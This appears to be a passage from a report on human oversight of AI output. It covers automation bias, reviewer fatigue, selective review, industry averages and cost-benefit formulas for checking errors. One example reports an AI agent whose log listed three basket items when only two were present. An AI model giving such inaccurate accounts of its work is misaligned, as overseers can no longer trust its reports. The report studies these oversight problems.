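Doctors can also gain little from using an AI system that outperforms them. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a trial published in 2024 in which 50 physicians diagnosed patients from written case descriptions. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians may have ignored good suggestions or asked the model the wrong questions, so they probably relied on it too little rather than too much.

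Adding a person sometimes improves the result. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), a conventional algorithm advised a language model on how much stock to order, and a person made the final decision. All three together did about 10% better than the better of two pairs, the person with the algorithm or the model with the algorithm. Vaccaro and colleagues also found in 2026 that results tended to be better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is a correlation across very different experiments, so it doesn't prove that dividing the work caused the better results.

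### How reviewers fail

The best-known cause of failure is automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

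These figures show that a qualified reviewer can follow bad advice even with the image on the screen. They don't predict how often radiologists go wrong in practice, because the suggestions were simulated and errors were probably far more common than a hospital would tolerate. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice left them less accurate than they were with no advice. It adds that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify.

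Reviewers also lose concentration when mistakes are rare. If one letter in 500 contains a serious error, someone who reads 50 letters a day will come across one about every two weeks. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises research in which people watching for signals missed a larger share of them as the signals became rarer and the watch grew longer.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) found that attention faded even over a few tasks. In their study, 36 people who knew some Python completed six short programming tasks with an AI agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning it passed the automatic checks but broke a requirement. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed just 28 of 71 silent defects. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence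 in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Two other tasks had errors that made the checks fail visibly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The 1 of 11 result comes from just six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Defects were also common in this experiment, so it shows how quickly people relax after a success but doesn't test what happens when errors are rare.

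Reviewers sometimes have too much to read. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave experts 20 minutes to check AI-awarded marks on 82 exam answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. The time limit was artificial, but the volume of agents' output at Anthropic creates a similar problem. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe approval fatigue, in which people who must keep approving an agent's actions stop paying attention.

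Over time, reviewers may lose the skill they need to spot mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues argue that using AI gives people fewer chances to practise the judgement that oversight depends on. Budzyń and colleagues reported a possible example in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). At four Polish centres, doctors working without AI found growths that can turn into cancer in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop.

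Finally, a reviewer may notice a mistake but be unable to act on it, like the advisory group that had no power over Ofqual's grading algorithm. Gaube and colleagues warn that such oversight makes people responsible for harm they have no means to prevent. Even formal authority may not help if a firm sets targets that reward staff for accepting output quickly. The frequency of this problem is hard to measure because approval records don't show which outputs the reviewer wanted to refuse.

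### The argument from policing

Giving reviewers more time and training could reduce several of these failures, but would also use up some of the time that AI was supposed to save. Relins and Birks argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (July 2026, awaiting peer review) that this problem is unavoidable when police use general-purpose AI for analysis.

Older, purpose-built systems include programs that estimate whether someone will reoffend. Such a program produces a score, and its developers can measure how often its scores are wrong. The officer's job is to add information the program doesn't have, such as that the person has just found work, and then decide. The officer doesn't have to repeat the calculation.

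A language model that summarises a case file does the analyst's own job. To find an error in the summary, the analyst must either know the correct analysis already, in which case the summary wasn't needed, or work it out from the file, which is the work the AI was meant to save. Relins and Birks conclude that a police force cannot have both the full time saving and meaningful oversight. They want forces to stop using general-purpose AI in operations until there is evidence of how it behaves in particular policing tasks.

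The argument that review limits how much time AI saves is strongest for omissions. Suppose an analyst needs four hours to read a set of witness statements and two hours to write a summary. If AI writes the summary, the analyst still has to read all the statements to find out whether it left out an important one. AI then saves at most the two hours of writing, minus the time the analyst spends comparing the summary with the statements.

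But checking can be much quicker than doing the work. A lawyer can look up a cited case far faster than they can find a suitable one, and a programmer can quickly run a test on code that took days to write. If the police summary gave the page for each claim, an analyst could check those claims quickly, but this would not reveal what the summary had left out. The time needed for careful review therefore depends on which kind of mistake matters most.

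### Selective review, better tools and accountability

A police force or company could also have people review only the doubtful cases. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity* with 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Another AI system and human raters checked the sentences for factual accuracy. The AI checker judged 87.7% of them correctly, and the raters, by majority vote, judged 80.6% correctly. When the raters decided only the 280 sentences on which the AI checker was least confident, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%.

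The gain depends on the share of cases that go to people ($q$) and on how accurate people ($h$) and the AI ($a$) are on those cases:

$$\text{gain} = q\,(h - a) = \frac{280}{1918} \times (71.3\% - 60.5\%) \approx 1.6 \text{ percentage points}$$

People were less accurate than the AI overall, but more accurate on the sentences that were hard for it. Having people rate 280 sentences instead of all 1,918 saved less labour than it appears, because each of the 280 received 5.5 ratings on average. That is about 1,540 ratings, compared with 1,918 if one person rated every sentence once.

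Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, had less success with a similar method on a wider range of questions, including science problems and detecting deception. Accuracy rose only from 68.9% to 69.3%, because the model was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. There was also less room for improvement, since people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. The participants were recruited online, and specialists might have done better.

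If a system can identify which of its answers are doubtful, people may have much less to review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

Firms can also choose which cases to review by what is at stake, but Relins and Birks point out that the stakes can change after the AI has done its work. An incident summary may look like routine paperwork until a supervisor uses it to decide whether a child is in danger. A police force that exempts such summaries from review would need a rule for checking them before anyone relied on them for a serious decision.

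Tools can make review faster without making it more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a new display for reviewing the work of an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. The display lists the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, participants found errors faster with the new display but judged the agent's answers about as accurately as before. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

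Jain and colleagues had more success when they showed raters only the search results and quotations that the AI had found, which raised overall accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%. When raters saw the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence, they relied on it too much. The improvement disappeared as the raters gained practice, so a firm using such a tool would need to check periodically that it still helps.

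Review can also be meant to make someone accountable for a decision rather than to make the decision more accurate, as when a claims handler approves Allianz's small payments. In policing, accountability is a good reply to Relins and Birks only if the officer responsible for an arrest understands the grounds for it and can refuse to make it. Even then, the force would have no reason to assume that the analysis behind the arrest is correct.

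### What a reviewer needs

Sterz and colleagues, cited by Faas and colleagues, propose that an effective overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over their own behaviour (which exhaustion can reduce, for instance) and the motivation to do the job properly.

Reviewers need information from outside the AI's account of its work. In an earlier study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a participant asked the agent to add garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. The agent's log listed three items in the basket, and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two. For the same reason, a claims handler should be able to open the customer's documents, not just the AI's summary. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an answer they see first, so it may also help to have reviewers form a view before they see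 the AI's answer.

Reviewers also need time. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Fixing the defect must account for some of the difference, so the figures don't show that five more minutes would have helped everyone. But if a firm gives reviewers only enough time to read an output once, they are unlikely to check it closely enough to catch defects like these.

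Expertise in the task matters more than familiarity with AI. In the same experiment, beginners fixed 16.7% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced ones 57.1%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but Dratsch and colleagues' more experienced radiologists also did better than less experienced ones. Experts in both studies still missed many errors, and the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms wrong.

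Feedback on missed errors may help too. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 27.8% to 51.4%. Everyone received the feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. In ordinary work, reviewers often hear about only one kind of mistake. For example, customers complain when an insurer wrongly refuses a claim but seldom when it pays too much.

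## How well an industry average predicts one firm's needs

A firm deciding how many reviewers to hire can usually find figures for its industry long before it has its own. In the MIT study, for example, workers accepted 49.8% of AI's legal answers and 69.0% of its answers for installation, maintenance and repair. Even if such an average is accurate, a particular firm's figure may be very different.

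### An average that fits no member

In an invented example, five insurers and five banks measure the share of AI output that their staff have to correct:

| | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 3 | Firm 4 | Firm 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers | 5% | 5% | 10% | 10% | 70% | 20% |
| Banks | 15% | 15% | 15% | 20% | 20% | 17% |

Four of the five insurers correct a smaller share of their output than every bank does, but one unusual firm pulls the insurers' average above the banks'. Every insurer is at least 10 points away from the insurers' average. A consultant who relied on the two averages might advise any insurer to hire more reviewers than a similar bank, even though most of these insurers make fewer corrections relative to their output.

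A pattern across groups can also fail to hold among the individuals in them. The classic example is W. S. Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), which used the 1930 US census. States with more immigrants had less illiteracy, with a correlation of −0.53 (later corrected to −0.46). Among individuals, however, immigrants were slightly more likely to be illiterate (+0.12). The two results differed because immigrants had tended to settle in states where people born in America read well. Researchers now call the mistake of drawing conclusions about individuals from figures for their groups the "ecological fallacy".

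A firm could misread the MIT data in a similar way. For individual tasks, Mertens and colleagues estimate that a tenfold increase in length lowers the acceptance rate by only about 6.6 points. Across the 22 job families, however, the correlation between average task length and acceptance rate is about −0.75 (calculated here from the published table, counting each family equally). A firm might conclude from this correlation that it only needs to check AI's work on long tasks, but the correlation also reflects the many other ways in which job families with long tasks differ from the rest.

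### How much job family explains

The acceptance rates can also show how much it helps to know which job family an answer belongs to. The calculation below, which Mertens and colleagues don't report, uses only the acceptance rates and numbers of grades in their table.

Each answer counts as 1 if the worker found it usable without edits and 0 if not. With an overall acceptance rate of 0.600, the total variance of these ones and zeros is:

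$$0.600 \times (1 - 0.600) = 0.24$$

The next step is to find how much of this variance lies between job families. For each family, we take the distance between its acceptance rate and 0.600, square it, and multiply by the number of grades, so that large families count for more:

| Job family | Grades | Acceptance rate | Distance from 0.600 | Distance squared | Grades × distance squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
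| Legal | 600 | 0.498 | −0.102 | 0.0104 | 6.2 |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 920 | 0.690 | 0.090 | 0.0081 | 7.5 |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 5,235 | 0.649 | 0.049 | 0.0024 | 12.6 |
| Educational instruction and library | 6,050 | 0.610 | 0.010 | 0.0001 | 0.6 |
| The other 18 families | 48,040 | | | | 101.1 |
| Total | 60,845 | | | | 128.0 |

Dividing the total by the number of grades gives the variance between families, and dividing that by 0.24 gives job family's share of the total:

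$$\frac{128.0}{60{,}845} \approx 0.0021 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.0021}{0.24} \approx 0.9\%$$

Job family therefore accounts for about 0.9% of the variation in whether an answer was usable. The rest is variation between answers within the same family.

The 0.9% helps little in guessing whether each of the 60,845 answers was usable. Someone who knew only the overall rate would guess "usable" every time and be right 60% of the time. Knowing the job families and their rates would change the guess only for legal work, the one family with a rate below 50%. Because that rate is 49.8%, the change would add only about two correct guesses.

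Lyu and Thompson calculated similar shares for the nine-point grades in their test set of 4,501 answers. Job family accounted for 2.7% of the variance, and the AI model that wrote the answer accounted for 5.8%. The models differed widely in age and ability, so a firm choosing between two current ones would probably see a smaller difference. Still, a firm's choice of model may matter more than the kind of work it does, and two firms in the same industry can use different models.

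Occupation accounted for 14.5% of the variance and the individual task for 22.7%, but small samples make the averages for these narrower groups unreliable. Multiplying each share by the reliability of the averages leaves about 2.0% for job family (2.7% × 0.731), 1.3% for occupation (14.5% × 0.093) and 1.5% for task (22.7% × 0.065). These estimates are too rough to rank the three levels, but they don't suggest that an occupation's average would predict much better than a job family's.

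### From single answers to whole firms

The 0.9% figure probably understates how useful an average is to a firm. Some of the variation comes from differences in how strictly graders judge rather than from the quality of the answers. More importantly, a firm planning its review needs to know its acceptance rate over thousands of outputs, not whether one output will be usable. Much of the random variation cancels out over that many outputs.

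Job family's share of the differences between firms depends on how much firms doing the same kind of work differ from one another. If $s$ is the standard deviation of firms' acceptance rates within a job family, the share is:

$$\frac{0.0021}{0.0021 + s^2}$$

| Standard deviation within a job family | Job family's share of the differences between firms |
|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 46% |
| 10 percentage points | 17% |
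| 15 percentage points | 9% |

We don't know which row is closest to the truth, because the workers in the MIT study graded answers to written scenarios, not the output of particular firms. Job family could be a fairly good guide if firms in the same line of work get very similar results from AI, but even in the first row, more than half of the variation would be between firms in the same family.

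An industry's acceptance rate would be an average over several job families. If half of an industry's AI output were legal work (49.8%) and half were office support (63.9%), its expected rate would be 56.9%. Averaging over different kinds of work brings industries' rates closer together, so industry averages built from the MIT figures would probably differ less than the rates for job families do.

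### How much industry explains in the German survey

Rost and Stephany's experiment comes closer to comparing firms, because one manager answered for each company and they recorded each company's industry. They report how much of the variation in managers' answers their statistical models explain as they add more information:

| Information in the model | Importance of human review | Likelihood of using AI instead of hiring |
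|---|---|---|
| Whether the work was standardised or complex | 0.6% | 3.7% |
| Also industry and firm size | 4.6% | 7.6% |
| Also the respondent's age and gender | 5.6% | 8.7% |
| Also AI use, past hiring and recruitment needs and difficulties | 7.8% | 22.2% |

Adding industry and firm size to the model raises the share of variation it explains in answers about human review from 0.6% to 4.6%. The difference, which Rost and Stephany don't calculate, is 4.0 percentage points for the two together. Industry alone added at most that much, and probably less. With 1,205 firms, the five extra variables would add about 0.4 points by chance, so most of the increase probably isn't due to chance.

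An explained share of 4.6% is of little use for predicting one manager's answer. Someone who guessed the overall average for every firm would make a certain typical error. Knowing the industry, the firm's size and the kind of work would reduce that error by only about 2.3%, since the typical error falls with the square root of the unexplained share:

$$1 - \sqrt{1 - 0.046} \approx 0.023$$

The low figure supports only limited conclusions. Ratings were close to the top of the scale, which left little room for any industry to stand out. The survey also had only four industry groups: information and communications technology, media services, knowledge-intensive services and manufacturing. Manufacturing includes makers of products as different as heart monitors and garden chairs. Banks, insurers and hospitals, where one might expect the largest differences, were not among the groups.

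The complexity of the work explained only 0.6% of the variation in managers' answers, even less than industry and size did. Yet complexity probably did affect those answers, so a factor can have a real effect and still explain little of the variation. The same may be true of industry. Neither factor is much help in predicting a single firm's answer, because most of the variation between firms comes from other factors.

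The firm's own experience with AI likely accounts for some of that. In the last row of the table, the explained share for using AI instead of hiring rises from 8.7% to 22.2%. Among otherwise similar firms in the same industry group, each additional type of AI in use went with a rating 0.26 points higher. A firm using four types would therefore score about 0.77 points higher than one using a single type, a larger difference than the 0.54 points between standardised and complex work. The same information hardly improved the prediction for human review, where the full model still left 92.2% of the variation unexplained.

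### Two insurers with the same error rate

Firms in the same industry can need different oversight. Suppose one British insurer sells travel insurance and another insures houses. Both use AI to decide how much a claim is worth, and both systems get 3% of claims wrong.

| | Travel insurer | House insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Typical claim | A delayed flight or a lost bag | Fire or flood damage |
| Data | Airline records and receipts | Photographs, builders' estimates and surveyors' reports |
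| What the system is allowed to do | Pay up to £300 by itself | Recommend an amount |
| Claims a year | 200,000 | 2,000 |
| Customers | Usually know what they are owed | May accept a low offer because they need somewhere to live |
| Staff | General claims handlers | Experienced loss adjusters |
| Existing checks | Software compares each claim with flight records | None before a person decides |
| Wrong decisions a year | 6,000 | 60 |
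| Average cost of a wrong decision | £40 | £20,000 |
| Total cost of wrong decisions | £240,000 | £1.2 million |

Suppose a person needs three minutes to check a travel claim and an hour to check a house claim. Checking every decision would take the travel insurer 10,000 hours a year and the house insurer 2,000. The travel insurer would do five times as much checking to prevent, at most, a fifth as much loss. It makes sense for the house insurer to have an adjuster examine every recommendation, while the travel insurer could check a sample.

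An average for the two firms would not help either of them. Wrong decisions cost the travel insurer £1.20 per claim and the house insurer £600. The average across all 202,000 claims is about £7.13, almost six times the travel insurer's cost and less than an eightieth of the house insurer's.

The travel insurer would also need someone to watch the total paid for each kind of claim, because its system could misread one policy clause and affect thousands of customers before anyone noticed.

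### Differences in work, data and AI use

The two insurers had the same error rate, but real firms are likely to differ in error rate too, partly because their tasks differ even within the same job family. In architecture and engineering, Mertens and colleagues' estimates imply that a tenfold increase in task length lowers the acceptance rate by about 8 points. An engineering firm that uses AI for one-hour site notes would therefore expect a higher acceptance rate than one that uses it for ten-hour design reports. In healthcare support, the estimates show no clear effect of length, so a rule based on task length that works for the engineers may not work for a care home.

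Firms also differ in how much information they can give an AI system. Mertens and colleagues supplied everything each task required in their test, but they note that doing so in practice may be difficult, expensive or restricted by regulation. They add that the cost of fitting AI into a business could be a particular obstacle for smaller firms. A small insurer with half its policies on paper might get worse letters than a large competitor using the same model.

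How much oversight a firm needs also depends on its staff and safeguards. A firm with inexperienced reviewers may need to give each of them more time or help, while one with thorough automated tests may need fewer reviewers.

Firms in the same industry differ in how much AI they use. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, the median large international bank had more than five times as many AI uses as the median financial firm.

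The German firms also varied widely. On average, they used 2.2 of the six types of AI in the questionnaire, with a standard deviation of 1.5. In response to Rost and Stephany's questions, 88 of 1,413 firms said they were already using AI instead of hiring for the kind of work described, and 68 of 1,416 said they generally did not use AI. These figures cover all four industry groups, so some of the variation may be between industries.

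A firm's finances can also affect its plans for AI. Among firms whose revenue had fallen and was expected to fall further, 41.9% expected AI to reduce their entry-level hiring, compared with 28.5% of firms whose revenue was neither steadily falling nor steadily growing. On average, the firms with falling revenue were still more pessimistic about hiring after Rost and Stephany accounted for industry and size. The survey doesn't show what happened to oversight at these firms, but a company that cuts junior jobs to save money may have fewer people to check AI's work.

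All this evidence is about how much firms use AI or expect to use it, not how often the AI makes mistakes. A direct test would have workers grade real AI output from many firms in each of several industries. Researchers could then replace the assumed values of $s$ in the earlier table with a measured value.

### What an industry average is good for

Averages are useful for planning large amounts of work, even when they hardly predict the result of any one task. If a legal team and a maintenance team each produce 1,000 AI drafts a month, then at the MIT rates the lawyers would have to correct 502 and the maintenance staff 310. At ten minutes per correction, that is about 84 hours of work for the lawyers and 52 for the maintenance staff. Newer models would probably lower both figures, but a company with both teams would still have reason to expect more corrections in the legal team.

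An average can also be a starting estimate for a firm that has no results of its own, though it should soon give way to them. Suppose firms' acceptance rates within a job family have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A random sample of $n$ graded outputs has a variance of about $0.24/n$, so it is as informative as the family average when:

$$\frac{0.24}{n} = 0.10^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = 24$$

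If the standard deviation were 5 points, the firm would need 96 graded outputs. In either case, it could collect them in a few days. The calculation also favors the industry average, because it assumes the published rate is accurate for the AI model the firm uses.

Industry may be a better guide to harm and legal duties than to error rates. A hospital's mistakes can injure patients, and a mortgage lender that scores applicants will come under the EU's rules for high-risk systems. A medical device maker must consider product safety laws that a publisher can mostly ignore. Neither the MIT study nor the German survey measured harm or legal duties across industries, so the low shares of 0.9% and 4.6% are not evidence against this. Knowing its industry helps a firm list the harms and laws it should consider, but it still has to review each use separately, because the law usually depends on what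 a system is for.

A firm that looked only at its own records could make the opposite mistake to the one Robinson described. In *Revisiting Robinson*, Subramanian, Jones and colleagues (2009) reanalysed his census data and warned that studying individuals without their surroundings can also mislead. Nancy Krieger, one of the researchers, told Harvard Medical School that one has to think about both the individual and the context.

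Other companies' experience matters most to a firm when errors are rare. Suppose an AI system invents an exclusion in one of every 1,000 letters that refuse a claim. An insurer that checked 500 letters would have about a 61% chance of finding no such error, and might conclude that the letters were safe. If 20 insurers with the same system each checked 500 letters and shared the results, they could expect to find about ten errors. That would be good evidence for all of them, including those that found none, as long as they used the system in much the same way.

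## How a firm can measure where it needs review

A firm can use its own records and a few tests to work out where review is worth paying for. It has to list what its AI systems do, find out how often each one makes mistakes and what those mistakes cost, and test whether its reviewers catch them. It can then choose a form of review for each task and repeat the measurements when something changes.

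### Listing tasks and permissions

Suppose an American insurer uses AI to write letters to customers and to decide how much to pay on claims. For each task, the insurer should record what the system can do without a person, how many outputs it produces a month, and which laws apply. The entry for claims might note that the system can pay up to $20,000 by itself.

Permissions belong on the list because they limit how much harm a mistake can do. If the insurer lowered the limit to $2,000, staff would have to decide the larger claims, but a $15,000 mistake could no longer happen on the rest. That may protect the insurer better than asking staff to glance at every payment.

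### When a review is worth its cost

Reviewing an output can prevent a loss, but it takes time, and a reviewer sometimes changes a correct output into a wrong one. The net benefit of reviewing one output is:

$$\text{net benefit} = p\,d\,L - (1-p)\,f\,M - c$$

Here $p$ is the system's error rate, $d$ is the chance that the reviewer catches an error, and $L$ is the loss this avoids. The chance of spoiling a correct output is $f$, the loss from doing so is $M$, and the review itself costs $c$. In this example, the insurer's reviewers catch 60% of errors and spoil 0.1% of correct outputs:

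| | Letters | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate ($p$) | 2% | 0.5% |
| Loss from a missed error or a spoiled output ($L$ and $M$) | $40 | $5,000 |
| Average loss avoided per review | $0.480 | $15.000 |
| Average loss from spoiled outputs | $0.039 | $4.975 |
| Cost of a review ($c$) | $1.500 | $4.000 |
| Net benefit per review | −$1.059 | +$6.025 |

Reviewing a letter costs the insurer about $1.06 more than it saves, while reviewing a payment saves about $6.03 more than it costs. The letters contain four times as many errors, but each error costs too little to justify the reviewers' time.

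In the payments example, the system gets 100 of 20,000 payments wrong. Reviewers correct 60 of those, which avoids $300,000 in losses. They also change about 20 correct payments to wrong ones, which costs about $100,000, and their time costs $80,000. After these costs, review saves the insurer about $120,000.

If the reviewers spoiled 0.2% of correct outputs instead of 0.1%, the net benefit per payment would fall from $6.03 to $1.05. Above about 0.22%, reviewing payments would lose money. For letters, the same doubling would only lower the net benefit from −$1.06 to −$1.10.

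*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives a simpler rule, under which an AI system should hand a decision to a person if its chance of being wrong exceeds the cost of the person's time divided by the cost of an error. This is the earlier rule with a perfect reviewer ($d = 1$ and $f = 0$), because the paper defines the right answer as whatever the person would have decided.

The insurer should review payments if the system gets more than 0.30% of them wrong. If its reviewers were perfect, the threshold would be 0.08%. A firm that assumes its reviewers are perfect may therefore pay them to check a system that does better without them.

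### Estimating the error rate

The insurer should estimate error rates from a random sample of its own outputs, which experts compare with the original documents. If they find no errors in $n$ outputs, the calculation the lawyers used for discarded emails gives an upper limit $p$ on the error rate (at 95% confidence):

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a firm finds no errors in 300 checks, the upper limit on the error rate is near 1%. Doubling the checks to 600, still without an error, halves the limit to about 0.5%.

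The formula assumes that the checks are independent. If one faulty template produced 300 letters, checking them all would reveal little about letters from other templates. It also assumes that the experts notice every error. If they catch only 60%, a clean sample of 300 is consistent with an error rate of almost 1.7%, so they need to check the sample more carefully than they would in everyday review.

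Finding no errors in a sample of 600 payments still wouldn't settle whether to review them, because the true error rate could be above or below the 0.30% threshold. The insurer would need about 1,000 error-free checks to be reasonably sure that the rate was below it. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) makes the same argument with an example in which checking stops being worthwhile below an error rate of 0.85%. It would take 352 error-free drafts to show that a system had reached that level.

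The error rate is also uncertain when a sample does contain errors. If experts found 10 mistakes in 2,000 payments, the estimate would be 0.5%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.24% to 0.92%. The net benefit per review would be between about −$1.80 and +$18.60. The insurer could sensibly keep reviewing payments while it gathered more data, because the possible gain is much larger than the possible loss.

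A firm pays more for a more certain measurement. In one comparison in *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026), cutting the accepted chance of a wrong conclusion from 5% to 0.01% roughly tripled the cost of using human checks alone. Combining AI scores with selected human checks cost 35% to 39% less than using only human checks. A firm might save less if its AI scores were as unreliable as those of the LLM judges Lyu and Thompson tested.

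### Estimating the harm

The loss from a wrong payment includes the money, the staff time needed to correct it and any harm to the customer. The insurer should subtract whatever it would recover without the review, for example by correcting the payment after a customer complains.

Counting only the firm's own losses can understate the cost of an AI mistake. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, estimated costs for content moderation, where AI decides whether posts break the rules and passes some cases to a person. They calculated the cost of a review from the reviewers' time and hourly pay, and the cost of a mistake from the future business the company would lose when customers left. On these estimates, a review cost about 64% as much as a mistake.

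If the reviewer is always right, that ratio means a review is worth its cost only when the AI's decision has more than a 64% chance of being wrong. But the estimate counts the harm to someone who sees a violent post or has a legitimate one removed only if that harm drives a customer away. Including the rest of the harm would justify more review.

If the insurer can't put a price on an error, it can calculate the price at which its decision would change. When a missed error and a spoiled output cost the same, this is:

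$$L = \frac{c}{p\,d - (1-p)\,f}$$

The result is about $136 for letters and $2,000 for payments. Managers don't need to know whether a wrong letter costs $20 or $60 if they are sure it costs less than $136. Lijo proposes a similar figure for deciding whether to use AI at all. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per 100 tasks is worth using only if an error adds less than 600 minutes of work.

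### Legal duties and catastrophic losses

The rule can't override a legal duty. An insurer in the EU that uses AI to price life cover for individuals will have to arrange human oversight even if, under the rule, review would produce a loss on every quote. The insurer can still use the measurements to choose between arrangements that comply.

The rule also doesn't work for catastrophic losses. Suppose a fault could make the payment system send $50 million to the wrong accounts in one night. After 600 clean payments, the chance of this on any one payment could still be between zero and about 0.5%, which puts the average loss per payment between zero and about $250,000. No realistic sample would narrow that range enough to be useful.

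A firm also shouldn't rely on an average if it might not survive the loss, because it couldn't make the money back on later payments. The insurer should prevent such errors directly, for example with a daily limit on total payments that only two managers together can raise. Firms should also directly prevent errors that could kill someone, rather than weigh them against a few minutes of a reviewer's time.

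### Testing the reviewers

The insurer can measure what share of errors its reviewers catch by planting known errors, which researchers call seeded errors, among genuine outputs, as in the earlier credit score example. It might add 100 wrong payments to a reviewer's usual work over several months, with a safeguard to stop them from going out. If the reviewer found 60, the true detection rate would probably be between 50% and 70%. Reviewing payments would be worthwhile anywhere in that range.

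The planted errors need to resemble real ones. A payment that ignores an exclusion on page 12 of the policy is a better test than a $1 million payment for a broken window, which is easy to spot. The insurer should also plant errors sparingly, perhaps one in every 200 payments, because people tend to miss more errors when they are rare. If every fifth payment is wrong, the test could overstate how well the reviewers catch errors in their normal work.

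A firm can measure how well people review by planting errors in the work they check. It has to measure the system's error rate on ordinary work, because the firm decides how many errors to plant. *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026), which describes an automated screening step for AI output, makes this distinction for its own tests.

Measuring how often reviewers spoil correct outputs takes far more data. If they spoiled one of 1,000 correct payments, the true rate could be anywhere from nearly zero to 0.56%, and reviewing payments loses money if the rate is above 0.22%. But the insurer only needs to recheck the payments that reviewers changed. In the example with 20,000 payments, reviewers changed about 80, and a second expert could find that about 20 of those changes were wrong. That would put the rate between about 0.06% and 0.16%, which is precise enough to decide whether to review payments.

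Reviewers' beliefs about an AI system can affect how carefully they check its work. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer that checked the figures in AI-written briefs against companies' financial filings. The reviewer missed no wrong figures when it was told the drafts' true error rate. When it was told a tenth of that rate, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs.

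Although people may react differently, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites five experiments with consistent results. Participants engaged more in checking AI output when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious. A firm should therefore make the source documents easy to open and tell reviewers the error rate it has measured, rather than the one the vendor advertises.

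### What oversight costs

The cost of reviewing one output is mostly the reviewer's time. At $40 an hour, a six-minute review of a payment costs $4. The cost should also include any harm from waiting. Kandikatla and Radeljić point out that an extra check can delay urgent decisions, such as those in a medical emergency.

A widely repeated figure suggests that oversight can cost more than the AI itself. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times opinion piece by an executive at the database company MongoDB, attributes the figure to the consultancy McKinsey. The article reports that human oversight accounted for 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of a banking customer service AI agent, while tokens, the units of text that AI suppliers charge for, accounted for 20% to 25%.

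The original is McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off*, which gives the same percentages but describes them as what such an agent "frequently" costs. They come from McKinsey's own analysis, for which it gives no sample size or method. They cover only variable costs, which exclude cloud infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent. The 70% for oversight is therefore a share of variable costs, not of the total cost of AI in banking. The share is probably lower for agents that write code, because they use many more tokens.

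The figure is still useful as a rough illustration. At the midpoint of each range, halving human oversight would cut the agent's variable costs by about 36%, while halving the price of tokens would cut them by about 11%. But McKinsey doesn't include losses from errors in these costs, so a firm couldn't tell from the lower bill whether it had saved money or just stopped catching mistakes.

Review also limits how much time AI can save. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated that GPT-5 would make experts 1.12 to 1.39 times as fast on *GDPval* tasks if they reviewed every output and redid the failures. Lijo calculates from the same data that experts could be at most 3.6 times as fast even if GPT-5 never made a mistake. OpenAI's announcement of *GDPval* described frontier models as roughly 100 times faster than experts, but that figure excludes review time.

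### Choosing a form of review

If reviewing the average output is worthwhile, as it is for payments, the next question is how long to spend on each one. In Lijo's model, the chance of finding an error rises with time, but each extra minute adds less than the one before. If six minutes catch 60% of errors, the next six catch 60% of those that remain:

| Time per payment | Errors caught | Cost | Net benefit |
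|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 60% | $4 | $6.03 |
| 12 minutes | 84% | $8 | $8.03 |
| 18 minutes | 94% | $12 | $6.43 |

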